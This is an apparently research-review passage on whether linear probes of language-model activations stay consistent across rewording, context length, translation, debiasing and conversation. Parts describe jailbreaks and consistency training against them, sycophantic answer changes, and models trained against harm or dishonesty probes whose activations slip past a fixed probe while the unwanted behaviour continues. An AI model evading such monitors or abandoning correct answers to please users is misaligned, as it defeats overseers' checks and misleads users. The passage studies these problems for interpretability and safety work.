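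These results point to a fault in the probe rather than a change in the concept. When the researchers trained the probe with attention weights but used the highest score at test time, it missed none of the long attacks, although it flagged 43.97% of ordinary long inputs. The signal must still have been present at individual tokens. Length was not the only problem, since the AlphaEvolve design missed 32.05% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, and the attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29.34%.

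Averaging causes problems even in much shorter texts. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on passages of one to three sentences. They then applied the probes to 32-sentence stories in which the concept appeared in only two sentences. When they used only the latest token's activations, the average output across 50 stories rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it afterwards. This pattern disappeared when they averaged all activations up to the latest token.

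On the short passages, averaging had worked better than using the last token in most layers of Llama 3 8B, so choosing a method on short texts alone would have favoured the one that failed on stories. But the latest token's reading falls once the concept has passed, so it is suited to checking whether the current sentence expresses ambition, but not whether any part of the story does.

Averaging can't explain every loss. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to flag invented facts token by token in Llama 3.1 8B. On long answers, probes trained on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. Long answers contain many claims and may simply offer more varied training examples.

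### The position of a fact

Models often answer less accurately when the relevant fact is in the middle of a long input, though newer models vary. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports near-perfect extraction at every position for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, while GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% for facts exactly halfway through. On questions that required inference, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to nearly 50% for facts in the middle.

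*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model with probe readings from the same models. Each input contained either 100 pairs of random codes, where the model had to find the partner of a given code, or 30 documents, one of which answered a question. A probe for each layer, applied at the last token, predicted which pair or document the model needed. The best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's answers wherever that pair or document appeared in the input, and it was almost perfect for the codes.

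Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell", but the probe detects only where the fact is. They acknowledge that a model could locate the right document without extracting the answer from it. Choosing the best layer also hides a difference between positions, because items in the middle took more layers to locate. A probe at a fixed early layer would have shown that the result depended on position. The model also tended to answer less accurately when the probe needed more layers to locate a document.

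Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, probed for the fact itself. Each input assigns a word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and the model then has to give the first key's word. They trained the probe on cases where the small model Qwen2.5 3B gave a wrong word from a list of about 50. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct word in 74% of these cases, compared with about 2% by chance. With 512 tokens, it recovered the correct word in only 39%.

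The reading therefore weakened with distance, and the model also answered fewer questions correctly. The reading probably fell more steeply than these figures show, because the figure for 256 tokens leaves out the fifth of cases that the model answered correctly, while at 512 tokens it answered none correctly. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, repeating the assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. Even small models do not usually fail this badly, since Gemma 2 2B answered 99.5% of the same kind of question correctly at 256 tokens.

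Models with other designs may not store the fact well. Mamba, for example, compresses everything it has read into a running, fixed-size state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) trained probes to read a person's profession from this state after the relevant entry. When the data flagged that entry, the profession was easier to read and the model retrieved it more accurately. The study concludes that Mamba's retrieval errors come from poor storage rather than from a failure to use a well-stored fact.

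## Whether the model or the probe has failed

When a probe reads two equivalent inputs differently, there are four main explanations. The model may no longer encode the concept in a form that a probe can read, or it may encode the concept along another direction. Alternatively, the probe may have learned a surface cue, such as alarming words, that the change removed, or it may be so noisy that some pairs flip whatever the model does. Each explanation has its own test:

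| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is no longer readable | Refit test at several layers, with more than one type of probe | New probes fail in the changed condition but succeed in the original one with equally many examples |
| The concept has another direction | Transfer test and refit test, both with hard negatives | The old probe fails and a new one succeeds |
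| The probe learned a surface cue | Hard negatives in the original condition | The probe fails before anyone changes the input |
| The probe is noisy | Flip rate on control pairs with only a trivial difference | Control pairs flip about as often as the tested pairs |

The hard negatives matter because a probe that learns a surface cue can seem to have found a new direction for the concept. Suppose a harm probe relies on violent words, and a translation replaces them with milder ones. The old probe fails, and a new one succeeds by learning the milder words, although neither detected harm. Testing the original probe on harmless English requests with violent words would have exposed the problem. A successful refit can mislead in other ways. For example, refitted truth probes may be detecting whether a city and country match, with the sign reversed, rather than whether the statement is true.

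Several explanations can apply at once. It makes sense to check for noise first, because noise affects every probe and much of the check is arithmetic.

### How many flips noise would cause

Some of a probe's errors come from content that is unrelated to the concept but pushes an activation across the threshold. The rest come from imprecise weights, because the training set was limited. Averaging the scores of several probes trained on different samples reduces only the second kind of error.

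Suppose a probe is 95% accurate in both conditions and errs independently on the two members of each pair. A pair flips when exactly one reading is wrong. The first reading is right and the second wrong in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of pairs, and the reverse is equally common. So 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs flip with no inconsistency in the model. If the accuracies in the two conditions are $a$ and $b$, the expected flip rate is

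$$a(1-b) + b(1-a).$$

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares image models with people, gives the same result in terms of agreement. Two observers who are each 95% accurate and err independently agree on 90.5% of items. If each is 71.9% accurate, the average in one of the paper's tests, they agree on only 60%, so a probe with that accuracy would flip on about 40% of pairs.

Errors within a pair are probably not independent, however. Both members concern the same fact and the same probe reads them, so a fact that misleads the probe in one wording will often mislead it in the other. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a simple model of such overlap. One classifier copies another's response with some probability, and otherwise responds independently with the same accuracy. They prove that the probability of copying equals Cohen's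 kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs in which both readings are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that independent errors would produce. If both readings have accuracy $a$, the flip rate is therefore $(1-\kappa)\cdot 2a(1-a)$.

| Errors of a 95% accurate probe | $\kappa$ | Flip rate |
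|---|---|---|
| Never fall on both members of a pair | −0.05 | 10% |
| Independent | 0 | 9.5% |
| Half of the readings copied | 0.5 | 4.75% |
| Always fall on both members | 1 | 0% |

Independent errors are therefore close to the worst case. Every flip requires the probe to misclassify one of the two inputs, so if 15% of pairs flip and the probe is 95% accurate in the original condition, it must misclassify at least 10% of the changed inputs. The tester can then investigate why.

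A flip rate below 9.5% does not show that the model treats the concept consistently either. If errors usually overlap so much that noise alone would flip only 4.75% of pairs, an observed flip rate of 9% is nearly twice what noise would produce. The best baseline is therefore the flip rate measured on pairs about the same facts that differ only trivially, such as two ordinary paraphrases in the same style. The tester can report this rate beside that of the tested pairs. The report should also include the probe's accuracy in each condition and the flip rate expected from independent errors.

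Kappa is a useful summary, but it is unstable for accurate probes because they make few errors to compare. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proves in general form that unequal accuracies also limit how high kappa can go. If a probe is 95% accurate in one condition and 85% accurate in the other, kappa cannot exceed 0.46, even if the probe repeats all its errors from the more accurate condition.

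### A harm probe on matched requests

The hard-negatives study by Balani and Panda cites a case in which probes passed an ordinary test and failed a harder one. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained difference-of-averages probes on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. In the first version of the paper, the AUC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.590 and 0.690 on 163 pairs, across three model families. The revised version uses new pairs and five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the fall is smaller on its main set of 70 pairs.

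Schwarz also trained classifiers on the text alone, using the frequencies of words or of short character sequences. The table gives the range of AUCs in the revised version. The last column covers three of the five models.

| Input to the classifier | Broad data | Matched pairs, no retraining | Matched pairs, after retraining on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
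| Word or character frequencies | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 | about 0.955 |

Word frequencies were almost enough to pass the broad test, so it was evidently easy to pass without detecting harm. The activation probes still scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of the matched pairs. The AUC was lower because topic also affected the scores. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests about explosives score 9 and 8, and those about locks score 5 and 4, both pairs are in the right order. But the harmless request about explosives outranks the harmful one about locks, so the AUC is only 0.75.

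No single threshold works well on such scores. With the threshold from the broad data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless counterparts. Yet they flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which contain alarming words. A probe can therefore pass a test with alarming words and still fail to separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic.

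Retraining the probes shows that the activations of three models still carried enough information to separate the pairs. That information may not have been about harm, because classifiers retrained on word counts did nearly as well. The pairs must still have differed in wording. When Schwarz had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 check them, it agreed with 94.2% of the harm labels but judged only 72.1% of the pairs to have the same form of request.

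Other results suggest that the failure came at least partly from the original direction. A probe that also accounted for how much the activations vary in each direction reached an AUC of 0.945 to 0.974 without training on any matched pairs. But it used different training requests, a different prompt format and an average over tokens, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Probes retrained on the 70 pairs also scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs, which makes it less likely that they had learned quirks of one set. The sets were built in similar ways, though, and could share cues.

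Activations sometimes contain information that a simple text classifier misses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that harm probes outperformed such a classifier on all eight test splits for each of four models, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20. But at their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in another dataset, OR-Bench. The study concludes that the probes respond to how harmful a request appears.

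### Control tasks

A refit test can also succeed because the probe memorises its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which one belongs to each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

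| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large neural network memorises arbitrary tags almost as well as it learns real ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking by selectivity can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer. The ranking could also reverse between two conditions of an invariance check, so refit scores should be reported with a control score for each condition.

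Two later papers object to the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, so it imitates a language task poorly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control is due to the probe alone. The activations may help by making each word easy to identify, so low selectivity does not prove that the probe is too powerful.

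Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the property, which seems too strong. If harmful requests contain the word "bomb" and harmless ones don't, a probe that detects only that word will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will be highly selective without detecting harm. Control tasks can expose memorisation, but exposing reliance on a cue that accompanies the real label requires hard negatives, such as harmless requests that contain "bomb".

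A control can test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when copied into another run. Activations from early positions help more often than those from late ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, which measures how easily a probe can learn position alone. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which leaves position as the only useful signal. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by 0.28 AUC on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent control for a harm probe would shuffle the labels within each topic.

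### Accurate probes on untrained networks

Even an accurate and selective linear probe may not show that the model has learned the property being probed. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from a known mathematical result that if a network with random weights computes enough different features of its input, some weighted sum of them will closely match almost any smoothly varying property. A linear probe can therefore read the property from a network that has learned nothing.

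They propose three further tests. The first reverses the probe by predicting the activations from the property. This works well if the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations, and badly if it is one of thousands of things that a probe could read. In a simulation, a probe could read the property almost perfectly from both a trained network and a random one, but the reverse prediction explained 99% of the variation in the trained network and about 20% in the random one. The trained network's figure depended on how it was trained, and was 78% without a penalty on large weights.

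The second test asks whether the property lies along the directions in which the activations vary most. The third tests transfer between two visual styles. The researchers drew scenes of people and animals in both styles and read their positions from the image network DINOv3. Ordinary probes explained 88% of the variation in position, but predicting the activations from position explained only 18% of the variation in activations, compared with 2% for an untrained copy of the network.

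DINOv3 can represent position and still have a low reverse score, because a general-purpose network has to represent much else. Kutluozen and colleagues say that low scores rule out only the strong claim that the tested properties dominate the representation. Truth or harm could likewise account for a small share of a language model's activations and still have the same direction in every wording.

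The transfer results are more relevant to invariance. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 between styles in DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in an untrained copy. The researchers emphasise that DINOv3 still did better than the untrained copy when the style changed, which is good evidence that it learned something general about position. But its correlation fell by nearly as much as the untrained copy's, so its directions were only partly shared between styles. Without the untrained copy, a tester could not tell how much of the 0.65 came from training.

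### Four criteria for a belief

When the concept is truth, researchers often want to know whether the probe measures what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Corresponding test |
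|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly correct where the model should know the answer | Ordinary test on held-out facts |
| Coherence | Readings stay the same under rewording, reverse under negation, and fit together for combined statements | Invariance and equivariance checks |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works for all subjects | Transfer test between subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Editing the activations and observing the output |

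An invariance check across wordings therefore tests coherence, and a transfer test between subjects, such as cities and arithmetic, tests uniformity. A refit test establishes neither. Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly count it as two ways of decoding if truth lies along the same line for two subjects but points in opposite directions.

Coherence alone is a weak requirement because properties other than truth satisfy it. One example is whether most Westerners believe a statement, which rewording doesn't change and negation usually reverses. High accuracy doesn't rule out that a probe is tracking this property, since the settled facts in a test set are mostly both true and widely believed. Common misconceptions can help separate the two properties because they are widely believed but false. Many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, would need their own test cases.

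Uniformity, meaning that a model represents truth the same way across subjects, allows a probe trained on known facts to be useful on questions whose answers nobody knows. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of them. So a failed transfer test is evidence against a common truth direction, but not against the model having any beliefs.

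Use is the hardest criterion to test. If editing a truth reading makes the model's answers worse, that is some evidence that the model relies on it. But the effect we should expect depends on what the model is doing, since a model that tries to deceive also benefits from accurate beliefs but would express them differently. The effect can also change with the context. After the chakra conversation, steering Gemma towards "Yes" made "No" more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs should be within a conversation, though they suggest that new information should not normally dislodge some of them.

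### Training a model to pass

Developers can also make consistency a training goal. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a clean prompt and a wrapped version of it. The wrapper may be a user's mistaken opinion about a factual question, or a role-play designed to get an answer to a harmful request. Their activation consistency training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

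$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^2\right],$$

the average squared distance between activations at matching tokens $t$ and layers $l$. The target activations come from the original model $\theta_0$ and stay fixed. This prevents the model from reaching a perfect score by computing identical activations for every prompt. The loss covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training at every token made the model behave erratically.

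Before training anything, the researchers tested whether matching activations would help. They copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. When they copied them at every layer, the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying them at one middle layer raised this only to 65%, so the suggestion must have influenced the answer through other layers too.

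They compared their method with output-based consistency training, which teaches the model to give the wrapped prompt the response it originally gave to the clean one. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally. The output-based method worked much better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 5.7% of the time on average after output-based training, compared with 38.1% after activation training. Output-based training also made the model more cautious, and it answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3%.

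As output-based training made Gemma 3 4B less sycophantic, the distance between its activations for clean and wrapped prompts increased. Someone using raw distance to check consistency would have concluded that the model was becoming less consistent. Activation training reduced the distance, as intended, but barely raised the probability of the responses that output-based training aims for. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods change the model in different ways.

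After activation training, a small distance on the training prompts shows only that the training worked. A small distance on new kinds of wrapper shows that the effect generalises, but the model may still have learned to ignore too much. If it ignores every opinion in a prompt, it will also ignore a user who correctly points out a mistake. The test set therefore needs wrappers that should change the answer as well as ones that should not.

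Training against a probe creates a further problem, because the model can change the probe's reading without changing its own behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower their scores on probes for harmful or dishonest replies. If the probes stayed fixed, the activations soon moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary while the unwanted behaviour continued. Such a model could have a flip rate of zero on an invariance check with the same probe, simply because the probe now classifies every reply as "harmless".

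Updating the probes after every training step prevented this and did change the models' behaviour. New probes trained afterwards could still detect harm and dishonesty about as well as before, so the training had not hidden these concepts from a linear probe. But the trained models rarely refused harmful requests and often treated them as harmless. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish. Classifying this reply as harmless would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the model had judged the request correctly.

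Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, compared three kinds of probe after training: the one used in training, others kept out of it, and new ones fitted to the finished model. In one experiment, they trained Gemma 3 1B to prefer replies that a toxicity probe scored low. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probes had AUCs of 0.977, 0.938 and 0.926 respectively. When a text classifier chose the preferred replies instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but new probes had an AUC of only 0.770. Training against a probe therefore does not always make a concept harder for probes to detect, and training without a probe may make it harder. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once, so the differences may be partly chance.

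Held-out and refitted probes can show whether a model has learned to evade one particular probe, but consistency training can also make a model consistently wrong. It extends whatever the model does on the clean prompt to the wrapped versions, so Irpan and colleagues used only harmful requests that the model had originally refused. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing forms of misalignment worse.

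## Whether internal checks catch what behavioural tests miss

When a tester runs a behavioural test and an internal check on the same matched pairs, the two can agree or disagree. The evidence falls into four groups:

| | Answers stay the same | Answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Readings stay the same | The pair passes both tests, though the model may be wrong both times. | Truth probes hardly move while models take back many correct answers. A model answers a Swahili request that a probe can still read as harmful. |
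| Readings change | A debiased job classifier still carries gender information. An altered stop sign keeps its label but loses its "octagonal" reading. | A long conversation about chakras reverses both Gemma's answers and its truth readings. |

An internal check can detect something new only when the model's answers stay the same but the probe's readings change. If the answers change, the behavioural test has already found the problem, and a probe can at most help explain it. A change in the readings alone is worth catching if it leads to trouble later, for instance when somebody retrains the model or uses it for another task.

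### Gender bias after debiasing

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) studied such a case in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. Their main task was to predict a person's profession from a short biography. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with about 120 million parameters, together with a linear classifier that predicts the profession from its activations. They used a collection of nearly 400,000 biographies in which many professions are unbalanced by gender. For example, only 15% of the software engineers are women.

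To measure outward bias, the researchers calculated the gap between how often the model recognised women and men in each profession, then correlated it with the percentage of women in that profession. A high correlation means that the model recognises women more readily in jobs that mostly women hold, and men more readily in the others. For the internal measure, they trained a probe to read gender from the activations, using increasingly large portions of the data. The score is higher if the probe learns to predict gender from less data.

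The researchers tried three ways of removing the bias from the training data. Subsampling drops examples, and oversampling repeats them, until each profession has as many women as men. Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". They then froze each trained RoBERTa and retrained only the classifier on the original, unbalanced data.

| Training data | Gender readability | Bias correlation | Bias correlation after retraining the classifier |
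|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling was easily the best method by the behavioural measure, but gender remained about as readable from the model's internal representations as before (the difference between 4.12 and 3.57 is not significant). Most of the bias returned with the new classifier. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. They found the same general trends with another model, DeBERTa.

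In a further experiment, only the classifier was trained, and RoBERTa was left as released. Subsampling reduced the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16 even though RoBERTa's activations were identical with and without it, so the whole improvement must have come from the classifier.

The internal measure also predicted the results of retraining better than the behavioural measure did. After retraining, the total gap across all professions ranked the four models, from most to least biased, as oversampled, original, subsampled and scrubbed. Gender readability had given exactly this order before retraining, whereas the total gap had ranked the subsampled model as least biased. Across individual runs, gender readability explained about 5% of the variation in the total gap before retraining and 45% after it.

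This is the clearest evidence that an internal measurement can reveal a problem a behavioural test misses, but it has limits. Retraining on unbalanced data brings back the original cause of the bias, so the result matters mainly to people who reuse a debiased model. Finding gender with a probe is not itself evidence of a fault, since the biographies contain words such as "she" and "he". A probe scored 5.61 on a RoBERTa with random weights, which is higher than on the model trained with the original data. The score is therefore useful for comparing models, but no particular value shows that a model is biased.

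The internal measure added much less on a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Gender readability explained 82% of the variation in the main bias measure before any retraining. A tester who had looked only at the outputs would have reached much the same conclusions.

### Hidden differences in newer models

A more recent study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), used 1,500 true matched pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score and loan, but one applicant had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Gemma 3 12B approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence. Yet the average difference between the model's activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer, reaching a length of about 1,200 near the end of the network.

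The length of the average difference is weak evidence on its own, because activations tend to grow through the layers. The researchers therefore added the average difference to the activations of individual applications. At sensitive middle layers, this reversed nearly all of the decisions they targeted. In Gemma, pushing White-associated applications towards the Black average changed many decisions, while the opposite push had little effect. Qwen2.5 14B showed the opposite pattern. A behavioural test could not have shown this asymmetry, since the approval rates were equal.

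However, the researchers multiplied the difference by 5 to 40 before adding it. At its natural size, it had no visible effect on approvals. The experiment shows that the model can be made to use the information, but does not show that it is about to. Tripathy and Buckmann also made Gemma biased by rewriting the prompt and by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. They did not compare Gemma with a model that lacked the internal difference, so it is unclear whether the difference made these attacks easier.

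Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for hidden differences in how models treat a user's expertise. They computed a concept direction from sentences by self-described experts and novices, then asked three open models 2,000 professional questions, adding remarks such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The expertise score along this direction varied with the user's stated income, race and gender. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender.

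The paper concludes that behavioural tests underestimate the associations in these models. Its evidence on race and gender is thin, because the caption of its main figure describes those differences as not significant. Reading level is also a narrow measure of behaviour. An answer might be less detailed or more condescending without using shorter words, and another behavioural test could detect that.

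A wider behavioural test can find bias that a narrow one misses. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) describes a model with a stereotype score of 0.16 when it judged the plausibility of answers and 0.87 when it completed sentences. Finding this difference did not require reading the model's activations, so researchers should try more than one kind of behavioural test before crediting an internal check with a discovery.

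Internal differences are also not always defects. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that models gave more biased outputs when they failed to represent race in ambiguous uses of "black" and "white". It suggests that a model has to recognise that a text is about race before its safety training can take effect. If so, making the activations identical could make the behaviour more biased.

### Changed answers with stable readings

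In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) appear to have found many cases in which the answers changed but the readings did not. Their P-StaT framework tests whether 21 open models continue to accept true statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings after a change involving statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some of these statements come from fiction, such as one that places the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others use made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

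In the behavioural version, the researchers put 100 of these statements before a question asking whether a real fact is true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when a model accepted the fact without the added statements but not with them. With made-up names, the median retraction rate was 51% or 53% for cities and 49% or 67% for word meanings, depending on how the researchers generated the names. Fictional statements caused fewer retractions, between 17% and 34%. In the probe version, the rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word meanings.

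The behavioural and probe versions change different things. In the behavioural version, the model reads 100 extra statements. In the probe version, the model's input stays the same, and the researchers relabel the fictional or made-up statements as "true" in the probe's training data. The activations for the test facts are therefore identical in both probe conditions. A low retraction rate shows that the boundary between true and untrue statements hardly moves when some training labels change. It does not show how the probe's readings would respond to the extra text, so it does not establish that the models still represented the facts correctly while answering wrongly.

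A direct comparison would apply the original probe to each fact with the 100 statements placed before it. If the probe's readings stayed stable while the model's answers changed, the interpretation would be justified. The behavioural rates may also partly reflect the answer format, because "neither" counts as a retraction and a page of statements about places that don't exist could encourage a model to choose it.

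Other work better supports combining internal checks with behavioural tests. When a user questions an answer with a general doubt such as "Are you sure?", a model often abandons a correct answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that several attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, still strongly encode the correct answer when this happens. These heads may also help to suppress it. A behavioural test would detect the changed answer, but the internal reading suggests that the model needs to be made less deferential rather than given more knowledge.

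A stable probe reading does not always mean that the model's answer is correct. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5 7B's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied it unchanged later in the conversation. In 81 cases, covering 80 different questions, the model repeated a wrong answer when asked again, and the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the correct one. The probe seems to have tracked whether the model would keep its answer. On four other models, the pattern did not hold on new questions, so it may be specific to Qwen.

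Errors like those 81 can pass both kinds of test. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected only two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. A different behavioural test, in which Tran allowed the model to abstain, did somewhat better. The model abstained on 94% of these questions, compared with 62% of those it had answered correctly twice.

### Why outputs and probes disagree

When a probe gives the correct label but the model answers incorrectly, one possible explanation is that the model represents the truth but outputs something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this explanation fits. It compared probes with direct questioning on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old, using general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

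| Dataset | GPT2-XL, answers | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, answers | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes did better every time, but only a minority of disagreements involved a confident probe contradicting a confident answer. The researchers distinguish three patterns. In "confabulation", the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the answers are each better on different questions. In "deception", a term they use without implying intent, the probe is confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. This last pattern was common only on CREAK, where the answers were close to guessing and a better prompt might have helped.

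Because the two methods made different errors, combining them sometimes helped. The researchers took a weighted average,

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{answer}},$$

and chose the weight $\lambda$ on separate examples. This beat the probe alone in four of the six cases. The largest gain was on SciQ with GPT-J, where accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%.

Part of the probes' advantage came from their labelled training examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on the labelled questions, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. Whether probes do better can also depend on the size of the model, as it did in a comparison with P(True) on typos and odd word order.

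### Predicting which answers will change

The most useful internal check would give a warning before the behaviour goes wrong. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a measure for this purpose. A probe first sorts statements into true, false and neither. Those it labels "true" count as the model's beliefs. The researchers then test each belief $P$ together with every other statement $x$ that the probe does not label "false", by having the model read "Given $x$, $P$." Graded belief stability is the share of these combinations in which the belief survives:

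$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}.$$

Here $\Pr(P \mid x)$ is the probe's probability that the combined sentence is true, and the threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of any statement that counts as a belief. If $t$ is 0.6 and the probe gives "Oslo is in Norway" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 after four other statements, its stability is 3/4. For city locations, measuring stability is close to an invariance check with irrelevant context, because the location of one city rarely affects that of another.

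The study covers 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and the same three subjects as P-StaT. The probability of a statement on its own predicted less than half of the variation in stability. To test whether stability adds anything, the researchers paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, challenged its answer three times, and recorded the probability $u_k$ of the original answer after challenge $k$. The average movement was

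$$M = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} |u_k - u_{k-1}|.$$

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Chance alone would give about 18, though the combinations share statements and model families, so they are not independent tests. The effects were small, with median differences in $M$ of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medical treatments and 0.022 for word meanings. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely positive in 11 and was entirely negative in one.

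The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that becomes more certain of its answer adds as much to $M$ as one that becomes less certain. It does not count how many answers flipped. Dies and colleagues matched the beliefs on the probe's probability, not on the model's own confidence in its first answer. If the model was also less certain in its answers about the unstable beliefs, a tester could have predicted the movement from the outputs alone.

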